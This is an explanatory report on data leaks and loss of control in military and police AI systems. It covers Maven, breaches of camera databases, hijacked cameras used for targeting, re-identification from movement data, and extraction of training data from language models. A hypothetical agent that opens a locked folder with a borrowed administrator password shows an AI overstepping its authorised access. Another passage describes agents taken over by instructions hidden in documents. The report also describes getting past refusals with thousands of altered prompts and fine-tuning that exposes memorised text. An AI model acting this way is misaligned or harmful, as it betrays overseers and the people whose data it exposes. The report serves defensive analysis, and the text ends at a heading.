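# Data leaks and loss of control in AI surveillance and weapons systems

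## What are these systems, and what counts as a leak or a loss of control?

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise people and vehicles, pick out possible targets, write and summarise reports, and steer weapons. The software needs sensitive information for these tasks, such as camera footage, location records, the names of informants and the positions of a country's own troops. Some of these systems also lead to physical action, such as an arrest or a missile strike. A leak occurs when sensitive information reaches someone not authorised to have it, through theft, error or a design fault. A loss of control occurs when the people in charge cannot direct, correct or stop the system in time.

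### From the sensor to the weapon

Suppose an air force watches a road with drones. A camera records video, and a radio link sends it to a ground station along with the drone's position and the time. Servers store the footage with months of older material. A model, which is software trained on examples, marks objects in the video that resemble trucks or missile launchers. An operator sees each mark as a labelled point on a map, perhaps next to a short summary of intelligence reports about the place, and decides what to do. If the operator decides to strike, an order goes to an effector, the part of the system that acts physically, such as a missile, a gun or an armed drone. A police camera network works in much the same way, but the physical act is usually a stop or an arrest.

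Data can leak anywhere along this path. An eavesdropper can intercept the radio link. An intruder can break into the servers, or an employee can copy files from them using a valid account. The model may hold recoverable traces of its training data. The operator can photograph the screen or send a summary to the wrong address. The effector also exposes data if it comes down in enemy territory with its memory chips intact.

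Control can fail at the same places. A decoy can fool the camera, an intruder on the servers can alter records as well as copy them, and the model can label a bus as a launcher. The operator may have no way to check that label, and if the link to the weapon breaks after the order is sent, nobody can call the weapon back. The servers probably matter most for leaks because they hold years of material. The last step probably matters most for control, because staff can correct a wrong point on a map but can't reverse a strike.

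### Four kinds of system

Recognition models turn sensor data into labels. A face-recognition model converts each picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Software then compares a new picture's list with those in a database and reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer people who are in the database but produces more false matches. Number-plate readers extract the characters and attach a time and place, so anyone with a few weeks of records can work out where a driver lives and works. Vehicle detectors draw a box around an object and attach a label with a confidence score.

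A decision-support system suggests targets or assessments and leaves the decision to a person. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. Maven began in 2017 as a project for labelling drone imagery. According to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Reuters, via Newsmax, 2026), the software now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and marks vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles as possible targets. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly proposed people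 and buildings to strike in Gaza, are also decision-support systems.

Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of roughly one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Human approval has to keep up with that pace, though the average doesn't show how long anyone studied a particular target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some of the list long before. The label "targeting system" is too narrow, because Maven also handles a good deal of ordinary military paperwork. Officials also say about 6 million pages of text pass through it each day, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

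Language-model assistants and agents are another kind of system. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, which lets it answer questions, draft documents and summarize long ones. An assistant replies to its user, while an AI agent carries out a task in several steps using software tools, accounts and networks. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned and tested Microsoft's Copilot in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. It summarized a handbook and a mission report well, but its suggestions for military uses changed from one day to the next for no apparent reason. They used a model of the GPT-4 generation, so this result is a poor guide to how consistent current models are. They also saw a "severe concern" about operations security wherever a military runs such models through commercial cloud services, and that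 reservation is less dated.

The Pentagon has adopted commercial AI models on a very large scale. It opened GenAI.mil, a portal to these models for its staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials have given different figures for how many people use it. A deputy undersecretary said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The lower figure may be out of date, since the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had already given it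 at the start of the summer, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

Staff can also build agents on the portal. Google's Agent Designer turns a plain-language description into a working agent, with no programming, for unclassified tasks such as listing action items or drafting award submissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*. In the summer, Stanley counted more than 100,000 custom agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, reports that personnel have deployed more than half a million since the launch, though far fewer may be in use on a given day. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the officer who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force credits an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division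 with cutting a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

Lauren Kahn's account of Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* is the best public description of how close language models come to weapons. Claude, made by Anthropic, was until early 2026 the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment and worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It had no connection to effectors, so it could not issue a weapon command.

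Kahn's account makes it seem unlikely that a chatbot could fire a missile in that deployment. But a model can still influence a strike without being connected to the weapon. Maven itself used Claude, according to the Reuters report, and a faulty summary can affect a strike if the person who orders it relies on that summary. Kahn was also describing the situation before the Pentagon began to phase Claude out after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The department has since launched Agent Network, a project to speed up battle management and targeting with AI, as Edwards reported, and Kahn's account may not apply to it.

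The fourth kind is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Some are decades old. In an interview published as AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed to shipboard defences that detect an incoming missile and fire by themselves, while the crew supervises but doesn't approve each shot. He also named loitering munitions, which circle in search of an enemy radar and dive on it. Land mines fit the definition too. The newer concern is weapons that search for people or vehicles nobody picked out in advance.

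The evidence that armies already use such weapons is thin; some use is plausible, but routine use is unproven. *'A moral red line'?* (Rabechault and Zamora, AFP) reports that they are "not yet in widespread use", but adds that analysts have noted their deployment by Russia in Ukraine and in American attacks on Iran. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says Russia has "reportedly" used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect, but it is also AFP copy, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Neither article identifies a weapon or a strike. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza are still under remote human control. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as autonomous. If a pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, a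 person has still selected the target, but a witness on the ground would see a drone that flies itself.

These kinds overlap in practice. Maven contains recognition models and has contained a language model. Gisel points out that designers can build autonomy into almost any weapon, including a missile or a bomb.

### Networks and secrecy

A flow of information counts as a leak when it reaches someone who is not allowed to have it. The United States classifies official secrets by the harm their disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The government also restricts access to and disclosure of controlled unclassified information, which includes many personnel and maintenance records. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with the right clearance may see a document only if they need it for an assigned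 task.

The American military runs separate networks for these grades. NIPRNet (the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information, and connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries material up to Top Secret. The models on GenAI.mil are authorised at Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. Officials want to go further, and in Harper's report the deputy undersecretary names SIPRNet, JWICS and the still more restricted Special Access Programs as destinations for the newest models. Maven has spread in the opposite direction. Until a licence agreement of 1 October 2026, only selected Marine units could use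 it, and only over SIPRNet. Now every Marine command can use it on any applicable network that its members are authorised to enter, as Terrill reported. The access rule stays the same, but there will be more accounts and therefore more logins that somebody could steal.

SIPRNet and JWICS depend on an air gap, the physical or logical isolation of a network from outside networks. Much of the isolation is logical, with encryption separating their traffic from other traffic on shared cables. An air gap stops outsiders from logging in over the internet, but an authorised user can still carry files out. The gap can never be complete, because video and software updates have to come in and orders have to go out. In the remarks that Edwards reported, Stanley said Pentagon approval for software can take up to two years. Rules that keep bad code out can therefore also delay fixing a faulty model.

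Language models make need-to-know harder to enforce. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, which sells security software, offered a hypothetical case in the MeriTalk article. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, and protects each set properly. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Under long-standing American classification rules, a compilation can be more secret than its parts, and a model makes compilation quick. If the person who asked isn't authorised to see the combined picture, the answer is a leak, even though no file has left its proper place.

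### Four ways to lose control

A *takeover* is a loss of control in which an adversary steers or deceives the system. For example, an attacker might broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make a drone land at the wrong airfield. In a *malfunction*, the system does something unintended without an attacker, as when a ship's automatic gun classifies a returning helicopter as a missile and fires on it.

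Under *nominal control*, a person formally approves the system's output but lacks the time, information or independence to judge it. This is harder to spot because the procedure looks intact. An example would be an analyst who had to clear several hundred proposed targets in a shift using only the software's own summaries. In Rabechault and Zamora's article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that an operator exercises real judgement and does not become "a rubber stamp". She was referring to decision-support systems, which armies already use widely, whereas the diplomatic talks about to open in Geneva at the time concerned autonomous weapons.

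An *unsanctioned action* is an act by an AI agent outside the scope its operators authorised. For example, an agent compiling a maintenance report might find a folder locked and open it with an administrator's password from another file. This is unsanctioned even though nothing malfunctioned and the report may be good. If the agent had been following instructions that an enemy hid in one of the documents, the case would be a takeover. The logs might look identical in both cases, so investigators may need weeks to tell which one occurred.

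Unlawful use is not by itself a leak or a loss of control. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the system carries it out exactly as ordered, nobody has lost control of the system. If police collect data illegally but only authorised officers see it, the data has not leaked.

Leaks and losses of control can cause each other. An intruder who steals a drone operator's login has caused a leak, and can redirect the aircraft if the control software accepts the login without a further check. Stolen technical details take longer to exploit. An enemy who obtains a copy of a recognition model can test camouflage against it until the model no longer recognises a tank. A loss of control can also cause a leak. For example, the agent with the borrowed password may copy what it finds in the locked folder into a report that goes to forty people, only three of whom were authorised to read that material.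 A precaution against one problem can also increase the risk of the other. Supervisors need detailed logs to reconstruct what an agent did, but those logs contain copies of any sensitive material the agent handled.

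## How do surveillance databases leak?

The best-documented leaks from surveillance systems began with ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a server open without a password. AI has done more to worsen these leaks than to cause them, because it gives operators a reason to collect far more material and lets intruders search it quickly.

### Why automation makes a breach worse

A burglar who stole the tape from an old shop camera got a few days of footage from one shop, and someone had to watch it to find anything. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier of number-plate cameras, told the Washington Post that its network has more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities and scans about 20 billion plates a month, according to Bored Panda's *Had An Abortion, Search For Female*. The cameras send their footage wirelessly to a database, where software catalogues it. An officer can then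 search for a green sedan with a flag sticker on the bumper without knowing the plate, as Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* explains. Many departments have also joined a national pool, so police in Texas can search footage from Massachusetts.

Anyone who breaks in with an officer's access can use the officer's search tool. Hackers could take over cameras long before such tools existed, but finding one person in the footage took teams of analysts weeks or months. Software can now do it in real time, according to *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026). Removing the search tool from the database would do more to stop a stalker than to stop a foreign intelligence service, because a service that steals the raw video can run its own recognition software on it.

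Victims of a face database leak can't repair the damage themselves, because they can't replace a face as they would a stolen password. A recognition model converts each face into a list of numbers called a biometric template. If the operator switches to another model, the old templates won't work in the new system. But a thief who has the old model can still compare the stolen templates with new photographs, and stolen photographs work with any model. An undercover officer could therefore remain identifiable for years after a leak, and legal limits on police use of biometrics wouldn't apply to the thief.

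### Five exposures

In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher at the non-profit GDI Foundation, found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese company that sells face recognition and crowd analysis. It held records on 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, the western region where China closely watches the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the records included national ID numbers, ethnicity, home addresses, employers and photos. Within 24 hours the database also recorded 6.7 million coordinates, which linked people to cameras and checkpoints with labels such as "mosque" and "police station".

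SenseNets had left this data unprotected for months, Reuters reported. The locations were current, according to Dawn's *Exposed Chinese database shows depth of surveillance in Xinjiang* (2019), so an outsider could have followed people as they moved. Gevers compared the company's IT skills to those of the early 1990s, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. Leaving a database open is a very common fault, but this one held 6.7 million sightings from a single day, more than any staff could have entered by hand.

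In 2021, an intruder breached Verkada, an American company that manages its customers' security cameras over the internet. The intruder got into a support account with administrative privileges, then used a flaw in the customer-support server to gain "Super Admin" rights, according to Duo, a security news site. The government's complaint blamed the company for careless handling of a scheduled server update. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, also alleged that Verkada did not require unique, complex passwords or adequately encrypt customer data.

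An ordinary security fault again let the intruder view more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The law firm Hunton reports that floorplans, audio recordings, Wi-Fi credentials and an AI feature called "People Analytics" were also exposed. Verkada said there was no evidence that the intruder had accessed more than some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both figures can be right, since the larger one includes cameras that the intruder could have viewed but never opened. Verkada later faced a fine, but The Record reports that it stemmed partly from marketing emails that broke spam law, so its size is a poor measure of the penalty for the security failure. An outside consultant had assessed the company's security only weeks before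 the breach, and the complaint alleges that Verkada left the weaknesses unfixed.

The Shanghai police database is the largest case and involves the least AI. On 30 June 2022 an anonymous seller offered 23.88 terabytes of police data for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000, according to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022). The files included names, addresses, national ID numbers and criminal records. Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach* reports that a dashboard for managing the database had apparently been open on the internet without a password for more than a year. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, considers "hack" misleading because nobody had to break in.

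The figure of one billion people comes from the sellers. Journalists who checked samples found the details correct, which suggests the data is real but doesn't confirm the total, and the Chinese authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak. MERICS's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* reports that the sellers also wiped the original database and left a ransom note, so the police lost the use of the data as well as its secrecy. According to MERICS, most of the material was unstructured text, which offered some protection in 2022 because analysing it automatically would have taken significant resources. That protection is now weaker because current language models can extract names, places and events from free text using few resources.

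In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician who investigates surveillance technology, found that Flock had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras open to anyone on the internet. These cameras pan, tilt, zoom and use AI to follow people. For 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter stood at an intersection in Bakersfield, California, and watched its live feed on a phone without logging in. Outsiders could also download 30 days of video, change settings and read log files, as SFist (2026) relays. They could delete footage too, including footage that may be evidence in police cases.

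Jordan worked out from the exposed feeds that one woman walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reports that Flock told police departments a small number of cameras had been part of a test with mobile carriers, and that it corrected the error promptly after learning of it. By that account, the exposure was a configuration error, but a camera that automatically follows a walker shows a stalker more of that person's movements than a fixed camera does.

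The best-documented case of 2026 also involved Flock, and two newsrooms, 404 Media and WIRED, examined the leaked files themselves. A group calling itself stegan0gram had taken down a Flock camera from above a road, copied its storage and passed the files on. Two sections of the storage were unencrypted, and one of them contained the key to the encrypted images and videos, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. In about three weeks, the camera had photographed some 50,200 vehicles and produced nearly 1.6 million images, or roughly 32 per vehicle. The software also detected people and recorded their position in the frame. It made mistakes, once taking a flag patch on a motorcyclist's clothing for a number plate.

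Storing a key alongside what it unlocks is an old mistake. The thieves also recovered the detection models, which WIRED ran on its own test footage. Someone with worse intentions could use the models to test disguises and plate covers. A Flock spokesperson called the removal illegal and said the company had never received a report through its official channels.

### Hacked cameras as a source of targets

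In wartime, an enemy may want a camera's view more than the records behind it. States have noticed that many camera feeds are unprotected. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that a 2026 scan found nearly three million such feeds worldwide.

*Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory by the NSA and other American and allied agencies, reports that from March 2022 a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, sent requests to servers that carry camera streams. The unit asked each server to describe its stream and tried to log in, often with the default password printed in the manufacturer's manual. If the login worked, the server returned a snapshot and technical details of the camera. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81.0% of the attempts were on cameras in Ukraine, 9.9% in Romania and 4.0%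 in Poland. The advisory gives no success rate. The agencies judge that the unit "likely" used cameras near border crossings, military installations and rail stations to track aid entering Ukraine.

Ukraine's security service, the SSU, described two cameras after the Russian attack on Kyiv of 2 January 2024. One was on the balcony of an apartment building, where residents used it to watch the surrounding area. Russian operators took it over, changed its angle and connected it to YouTube, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, so that it broadcast the city's air defences at work. The SSU says it has blocked about 10,000 cameras since the invasion began. This account comes from one side in the war, but it is consistent with the allied advisory.

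There is good evidence that Iranian hackers broke into Israeli cameras, but weaker evidence of what effect this had. In June 2025 an Iranian-linked group reached a server with live street video from Jerusalem, according to AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*. Iran launched widespread missile attacks on the city six days later, and Amazon's researchers call the timing "not coincidental". But the two countries were already at war and missiles were flying most days, so the timing proves little. In The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*, former Israeli cybersecurity official Refael Franco gave a more specific account, saying that Iranians were trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles had landed and improve their precision.

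The same thing happened when war broke out again on 28 February 2026. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) traced a surge of attempts to break into cameras in Israel, the Gulf states and Cyprus to servers that the firm attributes to Iran. The attackers looked for five known flaws in two Chinese brands, Hikvision and Dahua. One flaw dated from 2017, and all five had patches. Check Point considers the activity consistent with damage assessment for missile strikes. That is a reasonable reading, but the firm observed only network traffic, not whether missile crews used the cameras.

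Israel's reported use of Tehran's cameras is the clearest case of a surveillance network turned against its owner. Iran had installed tens of thousands of cameras in the capital in response to waves of protest. Two anonymous sources, one an intelligence official, told Kang and Mednick that Israel used hacked cameras to help find Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, whom it killed on 28 February 2026. One source said Israel had hacked almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and sent the information to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms then helped establish bodyguards' addresses, their routes to work and whom they protected.

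The evidence that Tehran's cameras were hacked comes from more than these two people. Opposition groups had leaked Iranian footage since 2021, and a senior member of parliament warned in September 2025 that Israel controlled the cameras at "our intersections". The evidence that the cameras played a part in the killing comes from anonymous sources, whose accounts agree with earlier reporting by the Financial Times. The cameras were also only one of several sources, so Israel might have found Khamenei without them. Kharade (2026), in *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei*, relays the Financial Times's account that phone networks were penetrated and that an American human source provided additional confirmation that morning.

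Other governments seem to have taken the lesson seriously. According to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, Russian security services responded to Khamenei's death by switching off cameras that protected Russia's leadership. Moving cameras onto a closed network would help, but Marrapese pointed out that a single disloyal insider can give outsiders access to it.

### Four points are enough

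The files on the bodyguards depended on following the same people day after day. Such movements can identify a person even when nobody has recorded a name. In *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of records from 1.5 million mobile-phone users, which gave the hour and antenna for each call or message. They drew a few random points from one user's record and checked whether any other user's record contained the same points. Four points singled out about 95% of the users, and two singled out more than half.

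A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose one phone in a hundred was near a given antenna in a given hour, and that the points are independent. In a file of 1.5 million phones, one point leaves about 15,000 candidates, two leave 150, and three leave one or two. With four points, the expected number of other phones that match is 0.015. Real movements are not independent, since neighbours may also be colleagues, but most real points are much rarer than one in a hundred.

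Suppose an army publishes "anonymised" phone records from a garrison town, with a random code in place of each name. An enemy analyst knows from social media that a certain officer attended a school concert on Monday evening, ran a race on Saturday morning and gave speeches at two ceremonies. The analyst looks for a code whose phone was near all four places at the right times. If only one code fits, the rest of that record shows where the officer sleeps, which bases he visits and when he is away. Even when a record is unique, the analyst needs outside knowledge like this to link it to a name, but it is easy to find for a public figure or an active user of social media.

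Blurring the data helps less than one would expect. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the places and times ten times coarser would leave about 79% of the original uniqueness, and the data would then be of little use for studying traffic. Their percentages apply to phone records, and number-plate records contain fewer but more exact sightings, but the same reasoning applies. If an operator replaces each plate with a fixed code, each code is still linked to a trail of places and times. If the operator computes that code from the plate with a public formula, the protection is even weaker, because an attacker can run every possible plate through the same formula.

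Removing names doesn't make detailed movement data safe to publish or sell. Totals, such as the number of cars that pass a junction each hour, are much safer, as long as each total covers many people.

### Is central storage safer?

A serious argument for keeping surveillance data in one well-run place is that a central operator can pay for a security team, patch every device at once and log every search. Thousands of shopkeepers with their own recorders will do none of this. The attacks on cameras in Ukraine and the Gulf support the argument, since they relied on factory passwords and flaws that already had patches.

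The stolen Flock camera also partly supports this. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert said the theft did not appear to have compromised the company's wider cloud network (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*). If so, the thieves got only a few weeks of data from one road. Central logs have also let outsiders check how police use the data, which a drawer full of tapes would not have shown. Engadget reports that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained records showing that Denver officers had run over 1,400 searches on behalf of the immigration agency ICE.

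The Verkada and Shanghai breaches are strong evidence against centralised storage. One account gave access to 150,000 Verkada cameras, and one dashboard exposed the files of Shanghai's city police. Centralisation probably makes breaches rarer but larger. Nobody has the figures to prove this, because small thefts from private recorders go unreported and central stores that never leak don't get news coverage.

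Central storage also doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice a leak. In November 2025 the researcher Joshua Michael found that he could get an access token from Flock's website without logging in. He used it to retrieve a list of device locations from Flock's outside mapping service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down*. His map shows 335,701 cameras, nearly three times the number Flock says it operates, so the list may include other equipment or old entries. Michael warned that someone could use the network to track staff at 22 sensitive sites, including the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. He reported the flaw immediately, but Flock apparently didn't fix it until January 2026.

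Flock says its cloud platform has never been breached. Michael replied that the company either knew about his download and kept quiet or never detected it. Both statements might be true if Flock defines a breach narrowly, since the list he downloaded came from the mapping service and not from the store of footage, but that definition is little help to a soldier whose route to work appears on the map.

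Search logs, too, reveal misuse only if someone reads them. A police chief in Georgia searched for the license plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m., according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by Bored Panda. She found out how he was tracking her when he told her in July 2024. Investigators arrested him in November 2025, and the case never reached trial.

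Keeping less data limits the damage from a leak, whether or not anyone monitors the system. In August 2026 Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, although customers can still choose longer. Under the new default, an intruder would find about a quarter as much data, but a week of commuting past plate readers can still supply more than four location points.

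## Can a model reveal the data it was trained on or given?

Deleting footage or reports from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Language models can sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, even when their makers have tried to prevent it. The best-known experiments recovered famous novels, and a secret report that appears only once or twice in the training data is probably much harder to recover. A model can also reveal documents it never trained on if the software around it fetches them for the wrong person.

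### Memorisation

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights. In training, software repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of a text, then adjusts the weights to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Most of what the weights store is general, such as grammar and widely known facts. But no general rule predicts an informant's phone number, so the model can predict it well only if the weights store the number itself. Storing training data in a form that someone can recover from the model's outputs is called memorisation. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) similarly explains it as a by-product of reducing prediction errors on unusual data.

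Models memorise only part of their training data. They are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times, and larger models tend to leak more, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The biggest concern for armies and intelligence agencies is probably fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, because it is the obvious way to teach a commercial model military material. Fine-tuning can also make personal information easier to extract, according to studies cited in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*.

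### Three attacks and the access they need

*Training-data extraction* recovers memorised text from a model's replies. In the usual laboratory test, researchers take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. An attacker needs only to send prompts and read the replies, though knowing how the text begins helps. *CTIGuardian* (2025) tested an attacker who has a copy of the training documents with the sensitive details removed and uses the remaining words as prompts. A spy could use a government report released with names blacked out in the same way.

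*Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which the attacker trains several imitation models, some with the record and some without it, learns how their outputs differ, and looks for the same difference in the real model. The attacker needs a copy of the record and access to the model's outputs, preferably with their probabilities. If a surveillance model was built from a watch list, an attacker who finds that someone's photograph was in the training set learns that the person was on the list.

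*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines *model inversion* as reconstructing a typical input or a sensitive attribute. If a face-recognition model returns a name and a confidence score for each picture, an attacker could start with a grey image, change a few pixels at a time, and keep every change that raises the score for one name. After enough rounds, the image may begin to approximate that person's face. The attacker needs either many queries that return scores or a copy of the model's weights.

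Membership inference works poorly on large language models because each passage has little effect on a model that trains on a vast amount of text and goes through it only a few times. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that membership is hard to define, since a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it, and a paraphrase can keep a sensitive fact without matching the original words. Testing a whole collection is easier than testing one document because the weak signals from each document add up. A spy with 500 stolen cables might learn that an agency trained a model on the collection, which would suggest that the cables are genuine.

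### What researchers have recovered

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could complete passages of its training data verbatim when given short openings. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever, and it eventually produced training text instead. Developers have since trained their models to refuse such requests and added filters that check the output.

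In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these protections hold. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and told them to continue it verbatim. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. They then measured the share of the book that each model reproduced in order and nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words, which are too long to match by chance.

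Given an unaltered instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers sent many altered versions of the instruction, with random capitals, swapped characters and shuffled words, until one worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 258 versions and then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 and stopped at the end of the first chapter, at 4.0%. The models can't be ranked by these figures, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, 90 days after the researchers had warned the companies.

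In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) got models to reproduce books without giving them the opening words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them descriptions of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors, whereas training on synthetic text led them to reproduce far less. The fine-tuning had therefore restored access to text that the models had memorised earlier and that their safeguards had only hidden.

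This attack requires permission to fine-tune the model, which ordinary users of a military system may not have. But an office could do something similar by accident. For example, it might plausibly train a model to expand an officer's brief notes into full reports, which resembles the fine-tuning that led the model to reproduce the novels.

Novels are unusually easy to extract, however. Copies and excerpts of *Harry Potter* appear all over the internet, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers could also check the output against a printed copy. A spy who extracts a list of supposed informants has nothing to check it against and can't easily tell memorised names from invented ones. The experiments show that refusals and filters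 don't erase memorised text, but not how often a model would reveal a fact from one classified report.

An agency could measure how readily a model reveals its training data before deploying it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a suitable test. Researchers repeated phone numbers a varying number of times in the fine-tuning data of two small models, then prompted each model with the words preceding a number and counted only exact matches. An agency could plant invented names in the same way. If the model reproduced none of them, that would be encouraging, but Liu and Mireshghallah's results are a reason not to treat it as proof, since text that ordinary prompts fail to recover may still be in the weights.

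### A mathematical limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D a set of training records, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

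Here P means probability, ε (epsilon) controls how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. In words, anyone who examines the finished model would see almost the same thing whether or not a particular record was in the training data.

Suppose δ is zero and a spy thinks there is a 50% chance that an informant's file was among the records. If ε is 0.1, nothing in the model can raise the spy's estimate above about 52%. The limit rises to about 73% if ε is 1, and to 99.97% if ε is 8, which is hardly a guarantee. A system with a large ε may still resist the attacks people have tried so far, but the mathematics gives little reason to expect it.

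Engineers usually meet the condition by capping how far one example can shift the weights at each step and then adding random noise. The noise hides traces of individual records but also makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare cases. Accuracy falls further with a smaller ε or with a smaller training set, which has fewer examples to average out the noise.

Differential privacy doesn't suit intelligence work well. An analyst often wants a detail that only one report contains, and a model with a small ε can't reliably supply it, since its answers must be nearly the same without that report. The guarantee also applies to each record separately, but many secrets appear in several records. If 20 reports name the same informant and ε is 0.5 for each report, the effective ε for the informant is 10, and the probability of a given answer with those reports can then differ from the probability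 without them by a factor of about 22,000. Treating everything about one person as a single record would solve this, but the agency would have to find every mention and add more noise.

Less demanding measures reduce memorisation but do not guarantee protection. Developers can delete duplicate passages, remove names, or leave randomly chosen words out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* warns that attackers can often reconstruct a removed name from the surrounding text. This is a particular risk with secret reports, where a job title and a town may be enough to identify someone.

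### Removing a record can expose it

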